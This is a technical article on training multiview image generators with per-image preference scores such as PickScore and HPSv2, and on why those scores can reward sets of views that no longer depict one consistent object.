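# Per-image preference scores and the loss of consistency across a generative model's outputs

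## What are per-image preference scores, and how are generators trained on them?

A per-image preference score is a learned function that takes a text prompt and one image and returns a number estimating how much people would like that image as an answer to the prompt. Researchers first built these scores to rank image generators, but soon began training generators on them too. The generator makes images, the function scores each one, and training shifts the generator towards higher-scoring images. This works well enough for someone who wants one good picture. But many uses need several pictures that belong together, such as views of one object for a 3D artist or the frames of a film, and scoring each picture separately does not measure whether they do.

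Suppose someone asks a generator for six views of a fox from cameras spaced around the animal. All six pictures are sharp, well lit and plainly foxes. Three show the fox's face from straight ahead, including one that should have shown the back of its head. Each picture would be acceptable on its own, but no fox could look like all six. In *Refining Few-Step Text-to-Multiview Diffusion via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) show failures of this kind, which they call the "multi-face" problem, in a generator they had trained on per-image scores.

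Six pictures have multiview consistency if they could all show one 3D object. This is a *set-level property*, meaning a property of a set of outputs rather than of any single output. PickScore and HPSv2, the scores in that experiment, are *per-item scores*, which are learned rewards that score one output (an image, a view or a frame) without taking the others as input. A *joint score* is a reward that takes the whole set as input at once. Zhang and colleagues also use a joint score called HyperScore, which rates several views of 3D content together for alignment with the prompt, geometry, texture and overall quality.

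### From noise to one image, and to six

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow matching models. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to real images little by little until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to undo the additions. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works back. At each step the network takes the present noisy image $x_t$ and the prompt $c$ and predicts a slightly cleaner image, and the sampler draws the next image from a bell curve around that prediction:

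$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $x_0$ for the finished image. Generation usually takes 20 to 50 steps. Faster variants need fewer than eight but often produce worse images. The early steps determine the layout and the late steps determine the texture. Flow matching models instead learn a direction of travel from noise to image, and normally follow it with no randomness after the initial noise is drawn.

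A model of this sort, run six times on "a fox", gives six different foxes. Specifying the camera position for each image would not be enough to make them match. *MVDream* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an eagle whose body fits the camera position in both the front and back views, but which looks straight ahead in the first and to its right in the second. *MVDream* instead uses a *multiview model*, which generates several views together from one prompt. This model relies on self-attention, the operation through which each patch of an image draws information from the other patches. It puts the patches of all the views into one long sequence, so that a patch on the back of the fox's head can draw on the front view while both are still half noise. A small network turns each camera's position into a vector, which the model adds to its encoding of the current step. The model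 trained on renderings of 3D objects, whose views agree by construction. For 30% of the time it trained instead on ordinary captioned pictures, with attention between views switched off, which preserved its range of subjects. With the weaker attention that video models commonly use between frames, content still drifted from view to view, even across eight frames that covered only 90 degrees.

*MV-Adapter* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) needs less compute. It freezes the image model and adds copies of its attention layers beside the originals. The copies contribute nothing at first and learn from 3D renderings how views relate. When the cameras are level, a point on the object appears in the same pixel row of every view, so attention along rows is enough. The model receives each viewpoint as a map of the rays that leave the camera. What it learns about agreement between views is therefore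 largely in the added layers. Zhang and colleagues later trained this generator on scores, adjusting the added layers together with the image model.

The failure with the three faces, known as the *Janus problem* after the two-faced Roman god, is older than reward training. An object acquires several fronts because each view shows its most typical side. The problem became familiar in systems that build a 3D shape by using a single-image model to judge the rendering from each angle. Shi and colleagues show a walking horse with two faces from such a system. They explain that important parts of an animal are hidden from some angles, and that a person allows for this by looking from several sides, while a single-image model tends to generate whatever the prompt describes again. Multiview models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *MVGaussian* (2024) notes that the details in their views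 often don't match as exactly as a unified 3D object requires.

### How PickScore and HPSv2 work

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues introduced PickScore in *Pick-a-Pic* in May 2023. They collected people's preferences through a free image generator on the web. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The version of the data used for the published score has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts.

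The score itself is a modified CLIP, a model that turns texts and images into vectors such that a caption and a matching picture point in similar directions. For a prompt $x$ and an image $y$,

$$s(x,y)=T\; E_{\text{txt}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(y)$$

where the two $E$ are CLIP's text and image encoders and $T$ is a learned scaling factor. Training adjusts the encoders so that score differences predict choices. The predicted probability that a user prefers image 1 to image 2 is

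$$\hat p_1=\frac{e^{s(x,y_1)}}{e^{s(x,y_1)}+e^{s(x,y_2)}}$$

and the loss measures the gap between this prediction and the recorded choice, with a tie counting as half and half. It follows that a lead of one point means a predicted preference of about 73%, and that the level of the score has no meaning by itself. If one added ten points to every image for a given prompt, no prediction would change. Published figures also come in different units. Zhang and colleagues put their untrained generator at 0.196 on PickScore, while other papers report values above 22 for theirs, presumably because they keep the factor $T$.

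On held-out prompts, PickScore matched the user's choice 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human judges and 56.8% for random guessing (the measure gives partial credit for ties). The human score reflects less badly on the judges than it may seem to, because they were friends and colleagues of the researchers and had to guess what strangers had wanted from their own prompts.

Kirstain and colleagues proposed replacing the standard measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), with PickScore, which scores each image separately. FID compares the statistics of a whole batch of generated images with those of real photographs and ignores the prompts. To support this change, they had people rank the outputs of nine generator settings. PickScore's ranking correlated with the human one at 0.917 and FID's at −0.900, so FID tended to favor the settings people liked less. Unlike PickScore,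 however, FID depends on the spread of a batch as well as its average.

HPSv2 followed a month later. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) worried that earlier collections drew almost entirely on one family of generators and on prompts full of style words. About 15% of the prompts in one popular database named the same illustrator, Greg Rutkowski. They had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts into plain sentences, collected images from nine generators along with real photographs, and hired 57 contractors to rank them. In the training set, one annotator ranked four images per prompt. Each ranking gives six pairs, for 645,090 in all, and the test set brings the total to 798,090. HPSv2 otherwise closely follows PickScore, using a CLIP model of the same size and the same kind of loss on pairs. The published score is the similarity between text and image times 100, and the generators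 in the original ranking all scored between about 23 and 29. On its own test set, HPSv2 predicted 83.3% of choices and PickScore predicted 79.8%, while two annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time.

In both collections, people chose between competing images for the same prompt. Neither collection includes judgements about whether two images belong together, and the resulting function takes only one image at a time.

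Two newer scores still grade one image at a time. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) criticised the CLIP backbone and the narrow range of quality in the older data, so they built *HPSv3* on a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, and 1.17 million comparisons. It also estimates the uncertainty of its scores. *HPSv3++* (2026) adds the generator's stage of training as an input, because a generator's images grow more alike during reward training. HPSv3's scores for them then move closer together, with the standard deviation falling from 1.07 to 0.82. The 2023 scores and data are still in use. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trains a nine-billion-parameter version of FLUX2 partly on PickScore and HPSv2, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) takes its user histories from the Pick-a-Pic data.

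### Three ways to train on a score

**Policy gradient.** Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat the denoising steps as a series of decisions. The state is the current noisy image together with the prompt, the action is the next, cleaner image, and the only reward arrives at the end, when the score grades the finished picture. Because each step is a draw from a known bell curve, the probability of the step actually taken is easy to compute, and the gradient is

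$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

The generator makes a picture, and training then makes every step that led to it more probable in proportion to the picture's score. Training needs only the value of the score, not how it was computed. For example, Black and colleagues trained a generator to make images that compress into small files.

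The prevailing version in 2026 is GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which came over from language models. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers on its use in generators since mid-2025. As *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the loop, the generator makes a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt from different starting noise, the score grades each, and each output receives an advantage

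$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes outputs that score above their group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable, with a limit on how far one update can go. Flow matching models also need randomness added to their sampling steps, because without it there is little to compare. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds this noise while leaving the overall distribution of images at each step unchanged. It also saves computation by training on samples generated in ten steps, instead of the forty used normally.

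GRPO compares the images in a group only by their scores. If the reward is PickScore, each image is scored separately, and its score is then compared with the group's average. Two identical images with high scores therefore receive the same advantages as two different images with those scores.

PickScore and HPSv2 are neural networks, so a generator can be trained by backpropagating through them. This means calculating how each pixel of the finished image would have to change to raise the score, then passing that information back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. ReFL and DRaFT both work this way. The signal is far more precise than a single score per image. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that both methods reached high aesthetic scores, but fidelity to the prompt and variety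 fell sharply. A policy-gradient baseline reached a lower aesthetic score. This is *over-optimisation*, which means raising a proxy score past the point where the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Their own method avoids the long chain of denoising steps by estimating the finished image from a half-finished one and taking the gradient there.

**Preference optimisation on pairs.** Diffusion-DPO, an adaptation of a method for language models called direct preference optimisation, dispenses with grades during training. It needs pairs of images for the same prompt, a winner $x^w$ and a loser $x^l$, and maximises

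$$\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\Big]\Big)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the *base model*, the generator before reward training, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The generator should raise the winner's probability, relative to the base model, by more than the loser's. (For diffusion models the log-probabilities are sums over the denoising steps.) People can pick the winners, or a score can. If either judges images singly, the training carries the same limitation as the other two methods.

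All three methods extend easily to a multiview model. Zhang and colleagues treat the six noisy views as one state and sum the log-probabilities over views and steps. Whether training accounts for consistency depends on the reward for the final views, which can be the sum of six separate grades, $\sum_v R(x_0^v,c)$, or one grade for the set, $R_{\text{mv}}(\{x_0^v\},c)$.

### The KL penalty

A generator that pursues a score without restraint can wander far from anything its makers intended. The common safeguard is a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the trained model's output distribution away from the base model's:

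$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E\big[r(x_0,c)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the log ratio of each output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the base model. It is zero when the two models agree. For a single denoising step with fixed noise variance, it reduces to the squared distance between the two models' predictions divided by twice that variance, which takes little compute. The factor $\beta$ sets the divergence's weight, and the $\beta$ in direct preference optimisation has a similar function.

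When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the KL penalty in the Flow-GRPO experiments, their measures of image quality held up but the variety of the images collapsed. They report that training with a suitable penalty reaches the same reward, but more slowly. *Flow-DPPO* likewise found that a mild penalty ($\beta=10^{-3}$) improved the final result on a test of prompt-following without lowering the other rewards. But the KL penalty protects set-level properties only to the extent that the base model already has them, and it penalizes a drift that spoils the agreement between views no more than an equally large drift that changes the lighting.

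### Agreement and variety

Some set-level properties require outputs to agree. Six views of a fox must show the same fox, successive video frames must form one continuous motion, and a picture-book character must keep the same face from page to page. Variety is a set-level property that requires outputs to differ. Someone who asks for "a fox" four times usually wants four different pictures, but a generator that returned the same excellent fox each time would still get a high per-image score on every request.

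Consistent views of an object must differ in exactly the way the camera positions dictate, so reducing variety does not necessarily improve consistency. In the fox example, correct views of the same animal look quite different, since one may show the muzzle and another the tail. The set with three frontal faces is wrong because its pictures are too similar, and a bonus for similarity would make this problem worse. A bonus for difference would not fix it either, because a set showing six different foxes would also receive the bonus.

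## What happens when a multiview model is trained on per-view scores?

The most direct test is in a paper by Zhang and colleagues that appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. They trained a multiview model on PickScore or HPSv2 alone and compared it with versions that also trained on HyperScore. They report that the individual pictures improved while agreement between views got worse, and the example they print has the multi-face problem. But they publish no figures for these runs. In the closest run with figures, HyperScore had a small weight, and the overall grade fell clearly while the geometry grade fell only a little. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the sets got worse in some way than that their views stopped agreeing.

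### The generator and its training

The base model is MV-Adapter attached to LCM-SDXL, a fast version of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. It makes six views of 768 by 768 pixels in eight steps. Zhang and colleagues note that this speed typically reduces both agreement between views and image quality, so the base model was imperfect before training. They trained it for 70 epochs (rounds of generating, scoring and updating) on the names of 45 animals, a prompt set that Black and colleagues had used for single images.

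In each round, the generator makes two sets of six views for every prompt drawn. Ordinary sampling produces one set. For the other, the sampler takes the first denoising step, partly reverses it, and takes it again. It follows the prompt and the camera positions closely on the way forward and loosely on the way back. This detour, which Zhang and colleagues call a zigzag, tends to give better views, and training teaches the model to make equally good views without it. For each view $v$, the loss is roughly

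$$\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(x^{z,v})}{p_{\theta'}(x^{z,v})}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^{s,v})}{p_{\theta'}(x^{s,v})}-\big[R(x_0^{z,v},c)-R(x_0^{s,v},c)\big]\Big)^2$$

where $z$ marks the zigzag set, $s$ the ordinary set, $\theta'$ the weights before the round's update, and $R$ the per-view score. (The full loss sums over views and denoising steps.) Suppose the zigzag picture of a fox's left side scores higher than the ordinary picture of its left side. The loss then pushes the model to make the first picture more probable relative to the second, by an amount that depends on the gap in scores. If $R$ is PickScore or HPSv2, the size of that push does not depend on whether the left side matches the front.

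The loss also lacks a KL penalty. It compares the model with its own weights from the previous round, which limits each update but not the total distance from the base model. It remains unknown whether a KL penalty would have changed the results.

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues used 160 prompts from MATE-3D, a benchmark for 3D objects made from text. The generator had not seen these prompts in training.

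### HyperScore and MATE-3D

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced MATE-3D and HyperScore in *Benchmarking and Learning Multi-Dimensional Quality Evaluator for Text-to-3D Generation*. Half of MATE-3D's 160 prompts describe a single object, such as a can of Coke, and half describe several, such as a red apple on a ceramic plate. Eight text-to-3D systems each responded to every prompt, producing 1,280 textured meshes (surfaces built from small polygons, with color added). Twenty-one people turned each mesh around on a screen and graded it from 0 to 10 for alignment with the prompt, geometry, texture and overall quality. The researchers dropped four raters' grades as unreliable and averaged the rest.

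HyperScore predicts those averages from six renderings of the mesh: four from the sides, one from above and one from below. CLIP's image encoder converts each rendering separately into a vector for every small patch of the picture. For each of the four qualities $i$, HyperScore then takes a weighted average of all the patches in all the views,

$$f^i=\sum_{m=1}^{6}\sum_{n} w^i_{m,n}\,f_{m,n}$$

where $f_{m,n}$ is the vector for patch $n$ in view $m$. The weight $w^i_{m,n}$ is larger if the patch matches the words in the prompt that matter most for quality $i$. A small network combines this average with the prompt's vector, and a second one turns the result into a grade.

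HyperScore worked well for its original purpose. On prompts left out of training, its rank correlation with people's grades was 0.79 for overall quality and 0.78 for geometry, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. HPSv2, averaged over the six renderings, reached 0.42 and 0.41. So a per-view score carries some information about a 3D object's quality before anyone trains on it, though much less than HyperScore does.

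Zhang and colleagues adapted HyperScore by giving it the multiview model's six pictures directly, without a mesh. They used the overall grade as their joint score in training and kept the other three grades as extra measures. They describe this reward as promoting geometric consistency across views. HyperScore may be poorly suited to that task, because it learned only from renderings of meshes, whose views are always consistent. A multiview model, unlike a mesh, can easily show the same spot on a collar as red in the front view and green in the side view.

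HyperScore averages patches from all six views without regard to which camera they came from, so shuffling the pictures, such as by swapping a fox's front and back views, would not change the grade. It also shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which may erase small mismatches before grading begins.

HyperScore could still detect some multi-face failures. Zhang, Cui and colleagues say that seven of their eight systems can produce objects with repeated fronts. They also told raters to consider "missing or redundant structure" when grading geometry, which includes a second face. If raters marked such objects down, HyperScore could have learned to associate an average with too much face in it with a low grade. It might therefore take points off a fox for having three faces but not for having a changing collar.

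In *MVReward*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a joint score that is closer to what this experiment needed. Their annotators ranked sets of generated views, and the views in a set can be inconsistent with each other. Their network has an attention layer that combines each view's features with those of the others. The score predicted 83.1% of human choices, compared with 81.5% without that layer. Even without it, a later part of the network receives all the views together, so the small difference does not mean that comparing views is unimportant. However, MVReward scores views against an input image, so Zhang and colleagues could not have used it unchanged for a generator that starts from text.

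Even a learned grade meant to measure consistency can capture geometry poorly. *GeoFlow* (2026) trained a video generator on a consistency grade from Google's Gemini model. The Gemini grade rose from 8.426 to 8.501, but a measure of geometric disagreement between frames fell only from 8.212 to 7.260. Training on rewards computed from the geometry lowered that disagreement to 4.594.

### Training on PickScore or HPSv2 alone

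Zhang and colleagues present the runs trained on a single per-view score in a graph and a picture. The graph plots HyperScore against PickScore, and against HPSv2, for several training methods. At similar levels of PickScore or HPSv2, the version trained on the per-view score alone has a lower HyperScore than a version trained to keep HyperScore above a threshold. This gap would be expected even if per-view training did no harm, because only the second version was trained to protect HyperScore. A comparison with the base model is needed to tell whether per-view training made the sets of views worse.

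The picture is more direct evidence about agreement, because a reader can see the extra faces without relying on HyperScore. Zhang and colleagues used the same random seed for every image they printed, so they didn't pick a lucky starting noise for one method and an unlucky one for another. But they did choose the prompt, and one example isn't enough to estimate how often the failure happens.

Some independent evidence supports this explanation. *Debiasing Diffusion Priors via 3D Attention for Consistent Gaussian Splatting* (2025) found that CLIP, the basis of both scores, rated 3D results with the Janus problem as better matches for their prompts. The match normally weakens from the front view to the back view, but repeated fronts kept it high in every view.

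Zhang and colleagues write in the main text that per-view rewards alone cannot guarantee agreement across views, which follows from how the scores work and needs no experiment. In the supplement they go further and write that training on such rewards tends to improve the images "at the expense of geometric consistency across views", an empirical claim that needs quantitative evidence.

### The run with a small weight on HyperScore

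The nearest numbers come from a run that trained on a weighted sum,

$$R(x_0^v,c)+0.1\,R_{\text{mv}}(\{x_0^v\},c)$$

with PickScore as $R$ and HyperScore's overall grade as $R_{\text{mv}}$. Zhang and colleagues rescale both scores within each batch so that they vary equally. A given rise in HyperScore, measured in standard deviations, therefore counts for a tenth as much as the same rise in PickScore. The table compares the trained model with the base model on the 160 MATE-3D prompts, with eight steps for both.

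| Measure | Base model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.204 | 0.220 | +0.016 |
| HPSv2 | 0.252 | 0.265 | +0.013 |
| ImageReward | −0.846 | 0.020 | +0.866 |
| HyperScore: overall | 6.67 | 6.25 | −0.42 |
| HyperScore: alignment | 6.69 | 6.22 | −0.47 |
| HyperScore: texture | 6.54 | 5.98 | −0.56 |
| HyperScore: geometry | 6.97 | 6.81 | −0.16 |

The gain on PickScore is large. With PickScore's scaling factor of about 100 restored, the score rises by 1.6 points, which corresponds to a predicted 83% chance, approximately, that a person would prefer a typical picture from the trained model to one from the base model. HPSv2 and ImageReward, another per-image score trained on human preferences, also rose, though neither was used in this run, so the improvement is probably not limited to PickScore.

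The 0.42 drop in overall HyperScore is moderate. The text-to-3D systems that Zhang and colleagues list for comparison score between 3.01 and 6.71, so the drop is about a ninth of that range. The score fell even though the training reward still included HyperScore. Training on PickScore alone would presumably have lowered it at least as much, though no published figure confirms this.

Within HyperScore, geometry fell least, by 0.16, while texture fell by 0.56 and alignment by 0.47. This pattern is harder to reconcile with a loss of agreement, because geometry should have fallen most if the main damage were that the views no longer showed one object. A person can judge texture and alignment fairly well from a single picture, yet the per-image scores all rose. The claim that the damage is specifically geometric therefore rests mostly on the curves and the picture, and the curves also depend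 on HyperScore.

Part of the fall may have a different explanation. HyperScore was trained on renderings of meshes, and training on PickScore may have moved the generator's pictures further away from that look. HyperScore might then score them lower whether or not the views agreed. When people graded the MATE-3D meshes, their overall grade was tied most closely to geometry and least closely to alignment. In this run, however, the overall grade fell about as much as alignment and much more than geometry, which fits this explanation but is only suggestive. Settling the matter would require people to look at the sets, or a measure that compares the views with each other.

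The small fall in geometry does not show that the views still agree, either. HyperScore's geometry grade mostly measures shape and structure, so the views could become less consistent without changing it much. The choice of test prompts also matters, because the multi-face problem only arises for subjects with a front. If training damaged the animals but not the apples and cups, an average over all 160 prompts would understate the damage to the animals.

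Zhang and colleagues report only one random seed for training, 42, so the variation between seeds is unknown. Two of their other runs give a rough idea of its size. Doubling HyperScore's weight from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered HyperScore from 6.83 to 6.68, although giving a score more weight should normally raise it. If that drop is due to chance, other differences of about 0.15 between single runs could be too. The overall fall of 0.42 is nearly three times as large and is probably real, but the fall of 0.16 in geometry could easily be noise.

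Using HyperScore as both training reward and test is less of a problem for this run than for comparisons with models that trained heavily on HyperScore. Training on a score usually inflates it, so the small weight on HyperScore should have pushed this run's result up, but it fell anyway. When Zhang and colleagues trained on HyperScore's overall grade alone, the average geometry grade on the animal prompts reached 9.92 out of 10. Zhang, Cui and colleagues found an average of 7.6 for 2,000 meshes from Objaverse, a large public collection of 3D models. Objaverse contains some poor models, and animals may be easy subjects, but it is hard to believe that the generated animals had almost flawless geometry. If such a model has a higher HyperScore than one trained on PickScore, part of the gap could come from inflation of the first model's score.

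Training only on animals might also make a model worse at spoons and cups, whatever its reward. ImageReward rose on the same test prompts, which is evidence against a general decline, but reporting HyperScore separately for animals and other subjects would be the best check.

### Related experiments

The per-view-only run was a minor comparison in one paper, and no other group appears to have published a repeat of it. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes four projects that used reinforcement learning or similar reward training on multiview models, including Zhang and colleagues' own. The other three rewarded whole sets of views. This is understandable, since a per-view reward ignores the consistency a multiview model is meant to produce.

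*Edit in 2D, Verify in 3D* (2026) reports a related ablation (a test that removes one part of a method). In it, an image editor is trained to make the same change across several views of a scene, with part of the reward coming from VGGT, a network that reconstructs 3D geometry from pictures. Without that part of the reward, the results showed severe ghosting (doubled or smeared outlines), which the paper attributes to inconsistency between the edited views. The test covered only scenes of faces. It also compared the results with the full method rather than with the editor before training, so the ghosting may be a fault that the editor already had and the remaining reward failed to correct.

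*Text-to-3D by Stitching a Multi-view Reconstruction Network to a Video Generator* (Narnhofer, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest case without reported harm. Its system, VIST3A, joins a video generator to a network that turns the generator's output into a 3D scene. One part of the reward measures the quality of single images, using HPSv2 and a CLIP score. Another part measures how closely the generated views match renderings of the scene from the same camera positions. Training on the quality part alone improved most of the paper's measures, while training on the matching part alone made the images blurry.

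That result doesn't rule out harm in Zhang and colleagues' setting. Narnhofer and colleagues kept training the generator on real multiview footage alongside the reward, so it kept learning how views fit together. Their benchmarks also mostly measure how the images look, and could have missed a modest loss of consistency between views. They also applied HPSv2 to renderings of the finished 3D scene as well as to the generated views. A scene built from inconsistent views tends to come out blurred or doubled, so HPSv2 can penalize the inconsistency when it scores a rendering, even though it scores one image at a time.

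## Why can a higher score for every image make the set worse?

Training on per-view scores makes sets whose views score well individually more common. If those sets are inconsistent more often than the rest, average consistency falls, even when the optimisation works perfectly. Some training methods add a second problem because they ignore how changing one view affects the scores of the others.

### The ideal result of training

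Let $x$ stand for a whole set of views $x^1,\dots,x^V$ and let $S(x)=\sum_v R(x^v,c)$ be the sum of their per-view scores. Training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ then seeks the distribution $q$ over sets that maximises

$$\mathbb E_q[S(x)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The best possible $q$ is the base model's distribution over whole sets, multiplied by an exponential of the summed score and rescaled:

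$$q_\lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\lambda S(x)}}{Z_\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\frac1\beta$$

where $Z_\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) calls this identity standard, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives a short proof for diffusion models. The proof consists of rewriting the objective as

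$$\beta\log Z_\lambda-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,q_\lambda)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $q=q_\lambda$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form of $q_\lambda$ to control theory of the mid-2000s and notes that researchers who fine-tuned language models largely rediscovered it.

The number $\lambda$ measures how strongly training favors higher scores. If one set scores a point more than another, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$, the odds stay the same. With no penalty, $\lambda$ is infinite and the ideal model produces only the highest-scoring sets.

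Taking logarithms shows what the training leaves out:

$$\log q_\lambda(x)=\log p_{\text{ref}}(x)+\lambda\sum_v R(x^v,c)-\log Z_\lambda$$

The reward is a sum of one term per view, with no term that compares two views, so any consistency between views has to come from the base model.

### When consistency falls

Let $C(x)$ measure consistency, for instance 1 if the views could all show one object and 0 if they could not. Its average under the trained model is

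$$\mathbb E_\lambda[C]=\frac{\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,C(x)\,e^{\lambda S(x)}}{\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\lambda S(x)}}$$

Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ brings down a factor of $S(x)$ in both sums, and the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb E_\lambda[C]=\mathbb E_\lambda[C\,S]-\mathbb E_\lambda[C]\,\mathbb E_\lambda[S]=\operatorname{Cov}_\lambda(C,S)$$

So consistency falls only when its covariance with the summed score is negative, meaning that higher-scoring sets tend to be less consistent. If the covariance is zero, a small increase in $\lambda$ leaves consistency unchanged to first order, and if it is positive, consistency improves. The summed score itself never falls as $\lambda$ grows, because its covariance with itself is a variance, which cannot be negative. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper on learning from human feedback,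 uses the same identity to show how a proxy can rise while the true value falls.

The formula's covariance compares sets that one model makes for one prompt. HPSv2's positive correlation with people's geometry grades on MATE-3D compares different systems across many prompts, so it doesn't show that training on HPSv2 would improve geometry. A score can easily rank good systems above bad ones and still rate the two-faced fox highest among the foxes that one system draws.

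### Two views of one animal

Suppose a model draws an animal from the front and from behind. In 95% of its pairs the front view shows a face and the back view shows the back of the head. In the other 5% both views show a face. A per-view score gives 1 to a picture with a face and 0 to one without. A correct pair then has a summed score of 1 and a two-faced pair has 2, so ideal training multiplies the odds of a two-faced pair by $e^\lambda$:

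$$\frac{P_\lambda(\text{two-faced})}{P_\lambda(\text{correct})}=\frac{0.05}{0.95}\,e^{\lambda}$$

| $\lambda$ | Two-faced pairs | Mean score per view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 89% | 0.94 |

The scores improve steadily while the pairs become less consistent. If $p$ is the share of pairs with two faces, the covariance between consistency and summed score is $-p(1-p)$. The share of consistent pairs therefore falls slowly at first, by just under five percentage points per unit of $\lambda$, and someone who checked only the beginning of training would see a modest problem. The decline is fastest when half the pairs have two faces, and it slows again when few consistent pairs remain.

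The same thing happens without training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. If someone draws 14 pairs from the untrained model and keeps the highest-scoring pair, that pair has two faces 51% of the time, as at $\lambda=3$. With 43 pairs, this rises to 89%. The model's ability to draw correct pairs is unchanged, but choosing by score selects its rare failures.

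A better base model delays this outcome but does not prevent it. If only one pair in a thousand had two faces, the share of such pairs would be 2% at $\lambda=3$ and 13% at $\lambda=5$, and it would pass one half just before $\lambda=7$. The share would stay at zero only if the base model never made such pairs, because zero multiplied by any factor is zero.

More views can make the problem worse. Suppose a model draws six views, and 5% of its sets have one extra face while 0.5% have two. If each extra face adds a point to the score, ideal training multiplies the weight of sets with one extra face by $e^\lambda$ and the weight of sets with two by $e^{2\lambda}$. At $\lambda=3$, sets with two extra faces grow from 0.5% to 51% of the output, twice the share of those with one.

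These numbers depend on the units of the score. If a face added a tenth of a point, $\lambda$ would have to be ten times as large for the same effect. Real scores are less crude than this one, but CLIP rates objects with repeated fronts higher, which suggests a similar bias.

### When a mismatch spoils the pictures

Suppose that a mismatch also blurs both views. This is plausible when the model shares information between the views as it draws them, since a patch that receives conflicting signals may come out as a blend of them. If the blur lowers each view's score by $b$ points, a two-faced pair scores $2(1-b)$ and a correct pair still scores 1. When $b$ is above one half, the two-faced pair scores less than the correct one and the covariance becomes positive, so the per-view score protects consistency even though it never compares two views. With $b=0.6$, the two-faced share falls from 5%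 to 2.8% at $\lambda=3$ and 1.9% at $\lambda=5$.

At $b=0.5$ the two effects cancel and the share stays at 5% for every $\lambda$. With a milder blur, $b=0.3$, the share still climbs to 28% at $\lambda=5$. Blur keeps the share from rising only if it lowers a view's score by at least as much as the extra face raises it. The blur that mismatched views cause in a rendered 3D scene, as in Narnhofer and colleagues' system, may be strong enough. But if a collar changes color between front and back, neither picture's score drops, so a per-view score doesn't protect against the change.

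The sign of the covariance can also change during training. Suppose a model's pairs are 80% correct, 5% two-faced and 15% failed smears that match nothing, with summed scores of 1, 2 and 0 respectively. At first, higher-scoring pairs are more often consistent because the smears score lowest. Training removes the smears, and the correct share rises from 80% to 82% at about $\lambda=0.55$. Once few smears remain, the two-faced pairs grow mainly at the expense of the correct ones, whose share drops to 67% at $\lambda=2$ and 44% at $\lambda=3$. An early improvement in consistency is therefore weak evidence of how consistency will change with longer training.

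Khalaf and colleagues list four ways true quality can change as selection on a proxy gets stronger: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and decline from the start. More than one turn is possible if consistency goes up and down repeatedly as the summed score rises. Which pattern applies depends only on the base model and the score. Ideal training changes only how much weight each level of the summed score receives, and keeps the base model's proportions among sets with the same score. A researcher could estimate the trained model's consistency in advance by sampling many sets from the untrained model and giving each a weight of $e^{\lambda S}$. The estimate becomes unreliable at large $\lambda$, when a handful of sets carry nearly all the weight. If consistency and summed score are independent in the base model, no value of $\lambda$ changes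 average consistency.

### How real training departs from the ideal

The percentages above and the covariance rule describe the ideal optimum. Real training uses a limited number of updates and samples, and often optimises a slightly different objective.

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) points out that practical methods usually penalise the divergence between whole denoising paths, which is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished outputs. They therefore also penalise changes to the paths that do not alter the finished images.

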